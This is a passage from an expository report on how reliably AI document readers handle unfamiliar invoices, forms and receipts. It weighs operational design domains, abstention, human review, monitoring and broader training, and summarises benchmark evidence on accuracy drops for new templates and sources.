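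*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) proposes ODDs for AI in general, with a separate risk assessment for each intended use. A car that drives itself safely on a highway in clear weather may not be safe on city streets or in a storm. Khlaaf compares this approach with aviation, where authorities certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements and have no procedure for a "generic" vehicle. Medical regulators likewise assess a device for its stated intended use. The Federal Reserve guidance recommends that banks start model development with a clear statement of purpose, and warns that even an accurate model can be high-risk if a bank misapplies it.

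An operational design domain can also be defined for systems that read documents. Kaakai and Adibhatla (2023), in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, define the domain of an aircraft system by its data instead of by driving scenarios. An invoice reader's domain might specify languages, file types, scan resolutions and whether handwriting is allowed. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), in its concept paper on machine learning, adds that the acceptable range of one condition can depend on another. For example, the system might read clean print at a low resolution but need a sharper scan for faded receipts.

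This approach assumes that people can list the conditions that matter and that something keeps other inputs out. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) explicitly calls for a pre-processing step, or some other part of the system, to ensure that the model receives only inputs from its defined domain.

The main drawbacks are the testing required and the loss of some automation. Five conditions with four possible values each give 1,024 combinations, not counting layout. Clerks will also type in some invoices that the software could have read, because nobody has tested it on invoices of that kind.

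Supporters concede that the list is never perfect. According to Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, an ODD can only approximate real conditions, and experts often leave it incomplete when the system is complex. They propose building it from recorded data instead. Each recorded condition i gives a new condition x a score αᵢ(x), which is 1 if the two are identical and falls towards 0 as they grow further apart. The scores combine as follows:

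α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − αₙ(x))

If two records give a new condition scores of 0.5 and 0.4 and the rest give 0, the total is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. With a threshold of 0.6, the condition counts as inside the domain. The method still depends on which conditions the firm measures. If it records resolution and language but not layout, a new layout won't change the score.

Khlaaf also concedes that estimating how likely an AI system is to fail is still an open problem, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. The Federal Reserve guidance acknowledges that material risk can remain even after rigorous validation.

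### Detection and abstention

An organisation could have its software detect difficult pages as they arrive, instead of listing every condition in advance. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector scores how unfamiliar an input is. In selective prediction, a related approach, the system answers only when its confidence is above a threshold. Otherwise it abstains, and a person or a fallback process takes over. Raising the threshold reduces coverage, the share of inputs the system answers, and should also reduce the error rate among those answers.

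Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, argues that models used in medicine, finance and transport need a way to respond to their own uncertainty, because unexpected errors there can do serious harm. The thesis proposes saving copies of a model at several stages of training and comparing their answers to the same input. If the copies disagree, the system abstains. This method needs no change to the model's design and takes less computation than training several separate models.

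This approach appeals to the firm because clerks would see the difficult pages whoever sent them, without a fixed rule for new suppliers. It works only if the pages the reader will get wrong score lower than those it will get right. Rabanser concedes that better calibration alone cannot ensure this. Suppose the reader is 95% confident about an invoice it misreads and 90% confident about two it reads correctly. A simple recalibration might lower these figures to 70% and 60%, which is closer to how often the reader is right. But the misread invoice still has the highest score, so any threshold that stops it also stops the other two.

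Rabanser also warns that someone can manipulate uncertainty scores to hide errors or deny service while the model's accuracy stays high. For example, a lender could artificially lower its model's confidence scores for applicants it would prefer not to serve.

How much abstention helps depends on who handles the cases that the system passes on. *READY or Not* (2026), which concerns AI agents that carry out business tasks, evaluates the agent and the human review path together. Suppose an invoice reader answers 900 of 1,000 invoices, with 9 errors, and passes the other 100 to clerks. The total is 14 errors if the clerks get 5 of those wrong and 29 if they get 20 wrong, although the software's performance is the same.

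Evaluations of selective prediction commonly assume that people who receive no AI output act as they would if no AI were involved. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) identifies this assumption and tests it with clinicians. In the firm, the assumption would mean that a clerk reads a rejected invoice exactly as carefully as before the firm bought the software.

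### A responsible person

Others want a competent person to be responsible for every output with serious consequences. This person could know things the training data doesn't include. For example, a clerk who sees a stationery bill for £1,250,000 can suspect a missing decimal point, even if the bill's layout is new to them, and can call the supplier.

European law gives further reasons for human involvement. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation generally gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Where a contract or explicit consent permits such a decision, the person can still obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 14 of the AI Act directs human oversight particularly at risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements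 for high-risk systems. On this reasoning, the reviewer's role is to deal with failures that testing and design did not prevent.

EASA applies a similar principle in aviation. At Level 1, the system supports a person who makes the decisions and carries out all the actions. At Level 2, the system can choose and carry out actions, but the person keeps full oversight, can override it at any time and remains accountable. EASA's concept paper does not yet cover Level 3, in which the system has full authority, partly because giving it that authority raises new questions about accountability.

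Human involvement has purposes besides catching errors. Khlaaf lists several roles from earlier work, including correcting outputs, taking over when a system fails, giving reasons for decisions, protecting the dignity of the people affected, bearing responsibility and slowing a process down. A loan applicant may want an explanation from a person even if the software read every payslip correctly. Evidence that reviewers miss errors would therefore weaken the case for human review as an error check, but some of the other reasons for it would still apply.

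To catch errors, though, the reviewer needs expertise, time, information and the authority to disagree. The Federal Reserve guidance defines "effective challenge" as critical analysis by experts who are independent enough to be objective and have enough standing to bring about changes. It applies the term to reviewing models rather than individual outputs, but a clerk who checks invoices needs much the same expertise, independence and standing. A firm that judges the clerk only by invoices processed per hour discourages careful checking.

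Checking 5,000 invoices a month, at one minute each, takes staff about 83 hours. A firm could save time by checking only large payments, but it would then lose the protection on small ones.

Supporters of human oversight also recognise its difficulties. The AI Act warns about automation bias. EASA considers the lack of transparency in complex models a major issue for users, and wants users to get understandable explanations, in the right detail and at the right time. Invoice software, for example, might highlight where on the page it found the total, so that the clerk can check the figure against the label beside it.

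### Measuring performance in use

Advocates of monitoring point out that no test before release can include everything that will happen afterwards. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report based on a literature review and workshops, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) note that most of these tests take place in controlled settings and that AI systems can give different outputs for the same input. An organisation that keeps measuring after release can find problems it did not foresee and use them to improve the system and the next round of tests.

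In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) make this argument about models that predict diagnoses or patients' risks. Clinicians' checks on such models are often manual and infrequent. Dolin and colleagues warn that serious harm may already have happened by the time anyone notices a decline in performance, and that average accuracy can hide a decline in one group of patients.

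They propose formal statistical tests. One kind asks whether the data have changed, and another asks whether performance has fallen by more than an acceptable amount. For the second kind, let M₀ be performance before deployment, M₁ performance now, and τ the largest fall the organisation will accept. The test compares two hypotheses:

H₀: M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ  
H₁: M₀ − M₁ > τ

If the invoice reader scored 98% before launch and the firm accepts a fall of two percentage points, the alarm should go off only when the evidence shows accuracy has fallen below 96%. The firm chooses in advance how often it will tolerate a false alarm. It can then work out how many invoices to check to have a good chance of detecting a real decline.

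Testing the data and the performance separately helps the firm avoid unnecessary repairs. Ten new suppliers may change the mix of layouts without reducing accuracy, and then the invoice reader needs no retraining. If accuracy has fallen, Dolin and colleagues suggest searching for the group with the largest decline, above a minimum size so that the search doesn't pick out two or three unlucky cases. For the firm, that group might be one supplier's invoices.

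This approach assumes that the organisation can obtain enough correct answers soon enough, and that it can tolerate the errors made in the meantime. An overpaid invoice is easier to tolerate than a missed diagnosis, because the firm can often recover the money. Monitoring also takes money and specialist staff time. Participants in the NIST workshops worried about privacy, because a monitoring team may need to read confidential material.

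Dolin and colleagues concede that correct answers are often late, expensive or unavailable. Their test for covariate shift also assumes that the right answer for a given input has not changed, which an organisation typically cannot verify without further testing. With complex data such as images, the tests need larger samples and may miss real changes. Their framework does not yet cover generative models, so a firm that reads invoices with one would have to adapt it. Rao and colleagues add that organisations lack trusted standards for monitoring and often don't know what to do when they find an anomaly.

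### Broader training

Broader training aims to reduce the number of unfamiliar inputs, while the other approaches limit the harm they cause. In the earlier example, 25% of the firm's documents were unfamiliar after it bought a competitor, and the software misread 115 in every 1,000. If broader training made half of those unfamiliar documents familiar, so that the software read them as accurately as the rest, errors would fall to about 68 in every 1,000 without extra clerks or a detector.

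Ben-David and colleagues provide a theoretical argument too. They proved an upper bound on error in use that depends partly on the distance between the training distribution and the distribution in use. Adding examples that resemble the new documents can reduce that distance. A developer that trains on documents from thousands of companies can also spread the cost over all its customers, whereas a single firm would struggle to collect examples from suppliers it doesn't have yet.

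The approach assumes that the next unusual document will resemble something in the wider training set, and that one model can do well on all of it. Training on more layouts won't help with a date that is ambiguous on the page. Collecting and labelling documents costs money, and larger models cost more to train and run. Customers usually cannot inspect the training data.

El Hachem and colleagues, who develop document parsers at IBM Research and ETH Zurich, acknowledge that wide training has not solved the problem and that vision-language models, which process images and text together, often fail on layouts unlike those in training. They improved their model's output by adding a page map from a separate detector, which marks each region of the page and labels it as, for example, a table or a heading. The parser receives these labels in the same markup it uses for its output.

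Some other systems cut out the regions the detector finds and give the parser only those, so the parser never receives a table that the detector misses. El Hachem and colleagues keep the whole page available so that the parser can still read what the detector missed. But the detector was trained on a collection that overlaps with the kinds of documents they want to process, so their method still depends on broad training, now in a second model. It also takes extra processing time.

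### Where the views conflict

The choice between these approaches depends on five questions that evidence can help to answer:

- How far does accuracy fall on unfamiliar documents, and does broader training prevent the fall?
- Can an organisation foresee the errors?
- Can a system recognise an unfamiliar input?
- Do human reviewers catch the errors?
- Does monitoring find a decline soon enough?

Khlaaf doubts that a model's breadth can replace limits on its use, because a general-purpose model has so many possible uses that nobody can assess the risks of all of them. Good performance on most tasks also does not show that the model is safe for a particular hospital or bank. A developer could reply that strict limits waste a model that handles nearly everything well. That reply is stronger if accuracy falls only slightly on unfamiliar inputs than if it falls sharply on a few kinds that nobody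 has identified.

The case for tested limits in turn depends on designers foreseeing the conditions a system will meet, and advocates of monitoring doubt that they can. Phil Koopman, a specialist in the safety of automated vehicles, gives an example in *Operational Design Domain Metrics (Metrics Episode 11)* (2020). Designers might prepare a car for the dry weather of Las Vegas, but it occasionally snows there. When it does, the car is outside its domain even though it hasn't left the city. Koopman accepts that an incomplete domain may be good enough if the system can always tell when events have forced it outside. A firm that relies on tested limits may therefore also need a detector, unless the system's errors fall into a few kinds that the firm can anticipate.

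Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that common detectors can't reliably identify inputs unlike the training data. Many of these detectors use a classifier that has learned only to separate familiar categories. Some measure how far an input's features, the internal values the classifier calculates from it, are from those of the training examples. Others measure how unsure the classifier is about which category to choose. Neither method measures whether the input came from a different distribution. A classifier trained on cats and dogs may confidently call an aeroplane a dog, because it never had to learn what distinguishes an aeroplane from both.

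Christensen and colleagues object to learned detectors for a different reason. Such a detector is itself a machine learning model, so in a safety-critical system it would need its own training, testing and operational design domain. This makes it harder to prove that the whole system is safe. An imperfect detector could still be worth having where safety is not at stake, such as in an accounts department.

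Khlaaf criticises organisations for using the phrase "human in the loop" without explaining what the human reviewer should do. They can then shift accountability to that person and neglect other safety measures. Rao and colleagues cite a related warning that people may be unable to keep up with the speed and complexity of the systems they monitor. These objections also apply to abstention, because passing a system's hardest cases to people helps little if they get those cases wrong. A supporter of human review would answer that a clear role and enough time can solve the problem, so the evidence needs to cover reviewers with and without these conditions.

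The objection to monitoring is that it acts after the event. Christensen and colleagues accept that reactive measures such as runtime monitoring and failure analysis can be effective, but consider them slow, costly and hard to scale. The delay can be long when an unfamiliar kind of input is rare. If the firm checks a random 5% of its invoices, it will check on average one of a new supplier's first 20. A supplier that sends four invoices a month takes five months to send 20, and the firm may have paid them all by then.

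## How far accuracy falls on unfamiliar documents

Reported falls in accuracy range from less than one percentage point to more than half of the original score. This variation comes partly from differences between the systems and partly from how researchers choose the test documents.

### Why a random split overstates accuracy

A test on randomly chosen documents includes no new templates, so it measures only how well a model reads more invoices from suppliers in its training data. Suppose a firm has 100 invoices from each of ten suppliers, trains a model on 800 of the 1,000 chosen at random, and finds that it reads 98% of the other 200 correctly. Each of those 200 has a template that appeared about 80 times in the training data.

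To estimate how it would handle an eleventh supplier, the firm can leave out every invoice from one supplier, train on the other nine and test on the one it left out. It repeats this for each supplier in turn. The results might be:

| Supplier left out | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices read correctly | 90% | 88% | 85% | 80% | 75% | 60% | 50% | 40% | 20% | 12% |

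The average is 60%, compared with 98% from the random split. If the firm had tested only suppliers A and B, it would have reported 89%, and with only I and J it would have reported 16%. Invoices from one supplier tend to succeed or fail together, so the test provides less information than 1,000 independent invoices would. If we treat the ten suppliers as a random sample, the average for future suppliers could plausibly be between about 40% and 80%.

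A firm can also hold out invoices from a later period for testing, although few of them may come from new suppliers. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) recommends holding out periods, institutions and templates, and reporting separate scores for known and unseen templates. It also warns that samples from a test institution are no longer an untouched test once a developer has used them to adapt the system. A vendor that tunes its system on fifty of a customer's invoices therefore can't use those fifty to show how the system handles new customers' invoices.

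Before holding out templates, somebody has to decide which documents share one. Laatiri, Ratnamogan and colleagues (2023), in *Information Redundancy and Biases in Public Document Information Extraction Benchmarks*, did this for two public collections. SROIE contains about 1,000 scanned receipts, from which a model extracts the business name, address, date and total. They grouped these receipts by business. FUNSD contains 199 scanned forms, and for each pair of forms they compared the printed questions:

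overlap = questions that both forms contain ÷ questions on the longer form

Forms were grouped by template using a question overlap threshold of 0.7. For example, if one form has 10 questions, another has 12 and they share 9, the overlap is 0.75, so they count as the same template.

By these rules, 75% of SROIE's test receipts and 16% of FUNSD's test forms had the same template as a document in their training set. Laatiri and colleagues then divided the documents again so that no template appeared in both the training and test sets, and retrained 14 models. They measured F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines precision (the share of the model's answers that are right) with recall (the share of the right answers that it found). On SROIE, the average F1 fell from 94.3 to 85.6. On FUNSD, which had less overlap to remove, the average fell by 0.5 points for models that use the layout and 3.5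 points for models that use only the text.

The SROIE result probably overstates the effect of layout alone. All receipts from one business have the same name and address, so a model could memorise the answers to two of the four fields. The new test set also contains different receipts, which may be harder for any model to read.

A later study separates these effects better, though on a simpler task. RVL-CDIP is a collection of 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against American tobacco companies, and models sort the pages into 16 types, such as invoice, letter and memo. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, found that 35.2% of all test pages, and 68.75% of test invoices, had a copy or another page with the same template in the training set. The true shares are higher, because their method missed about one matching pair in six.

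Larson and Leach scored the models only on test pages without a match in the training data. Image models that had never trained on RVL-CDIP did about as well on these pages as on the full test set, so the pages were not harder in themselves. After the researchers corrected wrong labels, models trained on RVL-CDIP lost between 0.9 and 3.1 points, which is how much they had gained from seeing similar pages in training. The loss is smaller than on SROIE, perhaps because recognising an invoice takes less detail than finding the total on it.

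A drawback of holding out whole templates is that the test may contain few of them. *FormStruct-Bench* (2026) divides 70 form templates into 49 for training, 10 for validation and 11 for testing. Each has 100 filled-in copies, so there are 1,100 test pages but only 11 test layouts. Replacing one finance template with a medical one would shift 9 percentage points of the test from finance to medicine. The test templates all have four to six regions, while the training templates have one to eight, so the score doesn't measure performance on very simple or very complicated forms.

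*DocILE Benchmark for Document Information Localization and Extraction* (2023) combines both kinds of test. Half of its test documents come from groups of similar layouts with few or no examples available for training, and the other half from groups with many. Each group with few or no examples contributes at most 20 test documents, which keeps one unusual layout from dominating the result.

### Documents from a new source

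The pages in the RVL-CDIP collection all date from 2006 or earlier and concern one industry, and nearly all are scans of paper. In *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Performance on Document Image Classifiers*, Larson, Lim and colleagues (2022) tested classifiers trained on this collection using documents from elsewhere. They gathered 1,002 documents of the same types, most of which had never been on paper, from web searches and DocumentCloud, a public repository with many government and legal records.

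Six classifiers scored between 87% and 93% on the usual test pages and between 56% and 79% on the new documents. The best of them, an image model called DiT, fell from 93.3% to 78.6%. The lack of scanner noise on the new pages doesn't explain the fall. When the researchers added artificial noise to make the pages look less clean, the scores of five classifiers changed by less than two points and DiT's fell by another eight.

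They also collected 3,415 documents that belong to none of the 16 types, including sheet music and court documents. A classifier that must choose one of the 16 types is always wrong on these, so the test measures whether its confidence is lower. Larson and Leach repeated the test in 2026 with 13 models and 2,915 such documents. Five older image models gave a random document of a known type a higher confidence score than a random document of none of the 16 types between 59% and 67% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Larson and Leach also set each model's confidence threshold so that it accepted 95% of the new documents of known types. At that setting, even the best model accepted 59.5% of the documents that belong to none of the 16 types.

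The 2026 audit also changes how we should read the older accuracy scores. A team of seven student volunteers spent about two years checking every label in RVL-CDIP, and about 10.5% were wrong. Among pages labelled as letters, the figure was 31%, and many of these were memos. Larson and Leach then retrained the models on corrected labels and tested them again on the 1,002 new documents. These are some of the results, as percentages of documents classified correctly:

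| Model | What it uses | Usual test pages | New documents | New documents, after training on corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Image | 89.3 | 61.4 | 73.1 |
| DiT | Image | 92.8 | 71.2 | 86.9 |
| Donut | Image | 95.2 | 78.9 | Not retrained |
| Word-frequency classifier | Text | 88.9 | 84.6 | 85.7 |
| BERT | Text | 92.3 | 86.6 | 91.7 |
| LayoutLM | Text and its position | 93.4 | 91.0 | 96.7 |
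| LayoutLMv3 | Text, position and image | 94.8 | 83.7 | 97.2 |
| SigLIP 2, never trained on RVL-CDIP | Image | 54.0 | 93.1 | Not retrained |

DiT's score on the new documents differs from the 2022 figure because Larson and Leach trained their own copy.

Much of the apparent drop in accuracy on documents from a new source came from errors in the training labels. Correcting the labels raised LayoutLMv3's accuracy by 13.4 points, almost all of it from handwritten pages. The model recognised 16% to 31% of the new handwritten pages when trained on the original labels, depending on the training run, and 93% when trained on the corrected ones. After the corrections, LayoutLM and LayoutLMv3 were at most 0.3 points less accurate on the new documents than on the corrected test pages. Models that use only the image were still 9 to 20 points worse on the new documents.

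These differences don't isolate the effect of unfamiliarity. The researchers admitted only clear examples of each type to the new set, which may have made it easier than the old one. SigLIP 2's results support this explanation, since it had trained on neither set and did far better on the new one. A fall of 0.3 points could therefore understate the loss from unfamiliarity.

### New templates for the same task

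*VRDU* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) tested how well models find the right values on a page, which is harder than classifying the whole page. It used two collections of American public records. One has 1,915 registration forms for agents of foreign governments and other foreign principals, in three templates. The other has 641 invoices and receipts for political advertising, in many templates. In the "mixed" test, the training and test documents have the same templates. In the "unseen" test they have none in common, so a model might train on two registration templates and be scored on the third. Each test uses 300 documents, and each score is an average over three training sets of the same size.

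Wang and colleagues tested four specialised models. *LMDX* (2023) later added a large language model, PaLM 2-S, which received the text of each line along with its position on the page. Before training on VRDU, it had practised extraction on payment documents and on a varied set of government forms, none of which overlapped with the test. With 200 VRDU training documents, the F1 scores were:

| Model | Registration, mixed | Registration, unseen | Advertising, mixed | Advertising, unseen |
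|---|---|---|---|---|
| LayoutLM | 87.9 | 70.5 | 44.7 | 44.2 |
| LayoutLMv2 | 89.2 | 72.0 | 46.5 | 46.3 |
| LayoutLMv3 | 89.8 | 62.6 | 45.2 | 44.4 |
| FormNet | 90.5 | 77.3 | 43.2 | 42.9 |
| LMDX with PaLM 2-S | 92.8 | 90.2 | 79.8 | 78.4 |

On registration forms, the specialised models lost between 13 and 27 points on an unseen template. On advertising documents, they lost less than one point. Their overall scores on advertising documents were low because the models badly extracted the thousands of table rows in them. But when Wang and colleagues gave every type of field equal weight, the scores were between 84 and 88 and the loss was still only about one point.

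A likely explanation is the variety of templates in training. A model trained on two registration templates can rely on the position or label of a field in those two, but one trained on many advertising templates needs more general cues. The advertising templates may also be more alike than the registration templates. Even with varied training, FormNet failed to extract the name of the TV station from one advertising document with a new template, where the name was next to the word "Station" instead of the usual label.

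The language model lost only 2.6 points on the unseen registration template. It already scored 86.9 there with ten training documents, higher than any of the specialised models scored with 200. This is a large practical difference for a firm with a new type of document, since clerks can label ten documents in about an hour (Wang and colleagues allow six minutes for each).

### Changes of structure and language

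In May 2026, El Hachem and colleagues tested a parser that converts page images into structured text. Its accuracy, measured by F1 score, fell from 84 on familiar kinds of page to 37 on more than 10,000 pages that the team had selected for their unfamiliar structure. The parser has only 258 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), far fewer than a general-purpose model.

Precision was 94 on these pages, slightly higher than before, but recall fell from 83 to 26. The text the parser wrote was usually on the page, but it left out most of the page. An accounts department could notice such omissions by checking for empty fields, but that check would miss a plausible wrong total.

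With a map of the page's regions in its prompt, the parser reached a recall of 90 and an F1 of 92 on the new pages, and scored 85 on familiar pages. The new pages were therefore probably easier to convert once the parser had the structure, so the fall from 84 to 37 may understate how much the unfamiliar structure lowered accuracy. Other researchers can't repeat the test because the team has kept the new pages private.

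The map helped less on Chinese pages, which made up only about 1% of the training documents. With the map, the score for reproducing tables on these pages rose from 1 to 36 out of 100, which is still poor. For running text, edit distance is the share of characters that someone would have to change, where 0 is perfect. It improved from 0.84 to 0.62 on Chinese pages and from 0.78 to 0.17 on English ones. The map can give the parser a paragraph's location, but the parser still has to recognize characters that were rare in its training data.

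El Hachem and colleagues also counted how often the parser repeated text without stopping on 26,000 pages from seven industries. The map reduced these failures from 3.9% to 2.4% of pages on average, and from 7.4% to 3.6% on human resources documents, which were among the least like the training data. A firm can easily detect such failures because the output exceeds a set length.

### The method of training

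The training method can also affect how well a model handles new types of document. *Infinity-Parser* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of training the same general model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to convert pages into text. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce the correct version of each page piece by piece. In reinforcement learning, it generates several versions of the whole page, a scoring rule grades them, and training makes the higher-scoring versions more likely.

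The score is the sum of three parts:

text = 1 − (characters to change ÷ length of the longer version)  
count = 1 − (difference in number of paragraphs ÷ correct number)  
order = 1 − (pairs of paragraphs in the wrong order ÷ all pairs)

If a page has five paragraphs and the model returns four, the count score is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. If it returns all five but puts two of the ten possible pairs in the wrong order, the order score is also 0.8. The model therefore scores higher when it gets the organisation of the page right, as well as the words.

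Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both used 43,000 documents. On a benchmark of varied English pages, the edit distance (lower is better) was 0.220 before either kind of training, 0.198 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.141 after reinforcement learning. The researchers also removed textbooks and slides from training and used them only for testing. On these types, the supervised model deteriorated more than the reinforcement learning model, which continued to improve with training.

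This suggests that the training method matters as well as the range of documents. But textbooks and slides were absent only from this additional training. The original Qwen model had learned from a much larger collection, which very likely included some of both, so the test shows how well each method preserved and used earlier knowledge. It is weaker evidence about documents that are entirely new to the model.

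### General-purpose models in 2026

Large general-purpose models have the broadest training. *CC-OCR v2* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models that process both images and text, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba. The benchmark has 7,093 samples and five kinds of task: recognising text, converting a page into a structured format, locating an item on the page, extracting fields and answering questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best scores for both recognising text, at 94 out of 100, and extracting fields, at 69. For the best models, assigning values to the right fields is therefore harder than reading the characters.

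Scores also varied by type of document. These are examples, out of 100:

| Model | Books | Reports | Forms | Receipts | Medical | Handwriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 86 | 85 | 80 | 72 | 83 | 69 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88 | 83 | 67 | 58 | 79 | 73 |
| GPT-5.5 | 73 | 81 | 69 | 54 | 47 | 63 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 82 | 85 | 52 | 42 | 38 | 67 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79 | 83 | 55 | 41 | 59 | 57 |

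All 17 models scored 13 to 43 points lower on receipts than on reports. Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.7-Plus had the same score on reports, to the nearest point, but were 30 points apart on receipts. A firm that chose between them using a test on reports would learn little about how well they read receipts.

Peng and colleagues also labelled each sample with ten conditions, including layout, text arrangement, image quality and capture method. Even the strongest models did notably worse on complex structures and on degraded or noisy images. Severe blur, creases or a distorted camera angle led models to omit and substitute text. Other weaknesses varied by model. Claude Opus 4.8 lost accuracy on text covered by smears or stamps and on dot-matrix print, and GPT-5.5 did worse on several non-Latin scripts.

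These scores are not estimates of the error rate in an ordinary office, because the researchers removed samples that even small models could read and kept many difficult ones, some from real production systems. Document types also differ in more than layout, since receipts are more likely than books to be crumpled or badly lit. Peng and colleagues therefore estimated the effect of each condition while holding the others constant, but the table shows simple averages without that adjustment. The scores date from earlier in 2026, and newer models may do better.

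### Whether broader training solves the problem

There is good evidence that broader training helps. In the VRDU tests, a language model with wide training lost less than 3 points on an unseen registration template, while specialised models lost at least 13. *LMDX* also directly tests one part of that training. Without practice on payment documents and government forms, the model's F1 on advertising documents was 11.4 points lower when it had ten training examples. This test used familiar templates, so it shows that varied practice helps a model learn a new task from only a few examples, but not how much it helps with a new layout.

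In the RVL-CDIP audit, SigLIP 2 classified 93.1% of the new documents correctly without having trained on RVL-CDIP. It outperformed every image model trained on the collection's 320,000 training pages, even those trained with corrected labels. Training on large collections of general images was better preparation for recent documents than training on old scans from one industry.

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared many image models on familiar and unfamiliar data, including photographs, satellite images and pictures of wildlife. Models that were more accurate on familiar data were usually more accurate on unfamiliar data too, and the two accuracies were closely related. This held across different model designs, amounts of training data and lengths of training. If the same is true of documents, a developer who improves a document-reading model on familiar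 invoices can expect it to improve on unfamiliar ones.

Accuracy on unfamiliar documents can be much lower than accuracy on familiar ones even when the two are closely related. Suppose three versions of an invoice-reading system get 90%, 94% and 98% of familiar invoices right, and 60%, 70% and 80% of unfamiliar ones. Each version is better than the last on both kinds, and one could predict its unfamiliar score exactly from its familiar one. The best version's error rate is still ten times as high on unfamiliar invoices as on familiar ones.

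The relation also has exceptions. Miller and colleagues found that it was weaker for some artificial distortions of photographs and for a collection of tissue images whose test images come from a different hospital. In the RVL-CDIP audit, Donut had the highest score on the usual test pages, 95.2%, but on the new documents it did worse than a simple classifier based on word frequencies, which had scored 88.9% on the usual pages. Larson and Leach conclude that accuracy on the RVL-CDIP test set is "a poor guide" to accuracy on contemporary documents.

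The pattern is more regular among models that use the same kind of input. The seven image models that Larson and Leach trained roughly follow it, and DiT is the most accurate on both sets. The pattern does not hold between image models and text models, probably because the words on an invoice have changed less since the 1990s than its appearance has. Accuracy on familiar documents may therefore be a reasonable guide when a vendor releases a new version of the same system, but a much weaker one when a firm compares systems that work differently.

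A new version of a model can do worse than the old one on some types of document, even when its average score is higher. In the tests by Peng and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 69.1 across ten types of document, slightly above the 68.4 for Opus 4.6. But on medical documents, Opus 4.8 scored 38, while Opus 4.6 scored 59.

Broadly trained models are also sensitive to the form in which they receive a document. Larson and Leach tested Jev 1.13, a commercial model that chooses from a list of options, on the same new documents in two forms. It classified 84.8% correctly from text extracted by an OCR engine and 95.4% from page images. Most of the difference came from handwritten pages, where it was right 22% of the time with the text and 80% with the image. In a separate test on the usual pages, they changed only the OCR engine and kept each text-based model's design the same, and accuracy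 changed by 4.1 to 8.3 points. A firm that changes its OCR engine can therefore lose accuracy even if it keeps the same model and suppliers.

Customers usually can't inspect a general-purpose model's training data, so they can't tell why it reads a strange invoice correctly. The model may have learned a general skill, or it may have seen thousands of invoices from the same accounting software. The problem also affects academic work. Larson and Leach surveyed 34 papers that report results on RVL-CDIP and found that 22 used models whose early training included the archive RVL-CDIP comes from, or a collection derived from it. Public benchmarks have the same weakness, because a developer may have trained on their documents by accident or on purpose.

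A benchmark of such models therefore can't show how much accuracy falls on out-of-distribution documents, only that accuracy is lower on some documents than on others. This limitation matters less to the firm, which can test the AI reader on its own private invoices and find the ones it gets wrong, whether or not unfamiliarity is the reason.

The evidence supports using broader training to reduce errors, especially for a firm that would otherwise train a small model on a few templates. But it gives no reason to assume that a broadly trained model is equally reliable on everything. The remaining weaknesses are harder to predict from the model's description and have to be found by testing.

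### Which limits a firm can state in advance

Staff can recognise when a document's language, handwriting, type or scan quality is unusual, and the differences in accuracy in the tests above are large enough to measure with modest samples. If an AI system reads 95% of clean receipts correctly but only 60% of crumpled ones, a firm could find this out by testing 100 of each, then tell its clerks to enter the crumpled ones by hand.

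For layouts, a firm can estimate how often its invoice reader will fail on new suppliers, but not which suppliers it will fail on. A firm with forty suppliers could test the reader on each one, without training on that supplier's invoices, and count how many fall below 80% accuracy. If none do, the firm can be 95% confident that fewer than about 7% of similar suppliers would. If three do, the limit rises to about 18%. Testing more invoices from the same forty suppliers would make each supplier's score more precise but barely change these limits.

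The calculation assumes that future suppliers will resemble the present ones. That is reasonable if the firm adds a few local suppliers each year, but if it buys a company in Japan, it would need a new test with Japanese invoices.

Before relying on the reader for a particular supplier, the firm could ask for ten of that supplier's old invoices and compare the reader's output with the pages. If the reader gets 60% of the supplier's invoices right and its errors are independent, it has only a 0.6% chance of reading all ten correctly, or about 8% if the firm tests five. The test is less likely to detect a small drop in accuracy, since a reader with 90% accuracy has a 35% chance of reading all ten correctly. It can also miss a problem that occurs only on certain invoices, such as those with a second page or a discount.

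The results apply only to the configuration the firm tested. A new model version, a different OCR engine or a switch from text to page images can each change accuracy by several points, so the firm needs to keep its test invoices and rerun them after each change. It should also avoid sharing them with the vendor, because training on them would raise the test score without making the system more accurate on invoices from new suppliers.

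## Kinds of systematic error

If an AI document reader takes the wrong figure as the total on a new supplier's first invoice, it will probably keep making that error, usually in the same direction, as long as the supplier keeps the layout. The model has learned a rule that worked on its training documents but fails on the new layout.

The direction makes a large difference to the cost. Suppose a firm processes 1,000 invoices and the reader gets every amount wrong by €10. If each error is equally likely to be too high or too low, and the errors are independent, most of them cancel out. The typical error in the total (one standard deviation) is:

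10 × √1,000 ≈ €316

If every amount is €10 too high, nothing cancels out:

10 × 1,000 = €10,000

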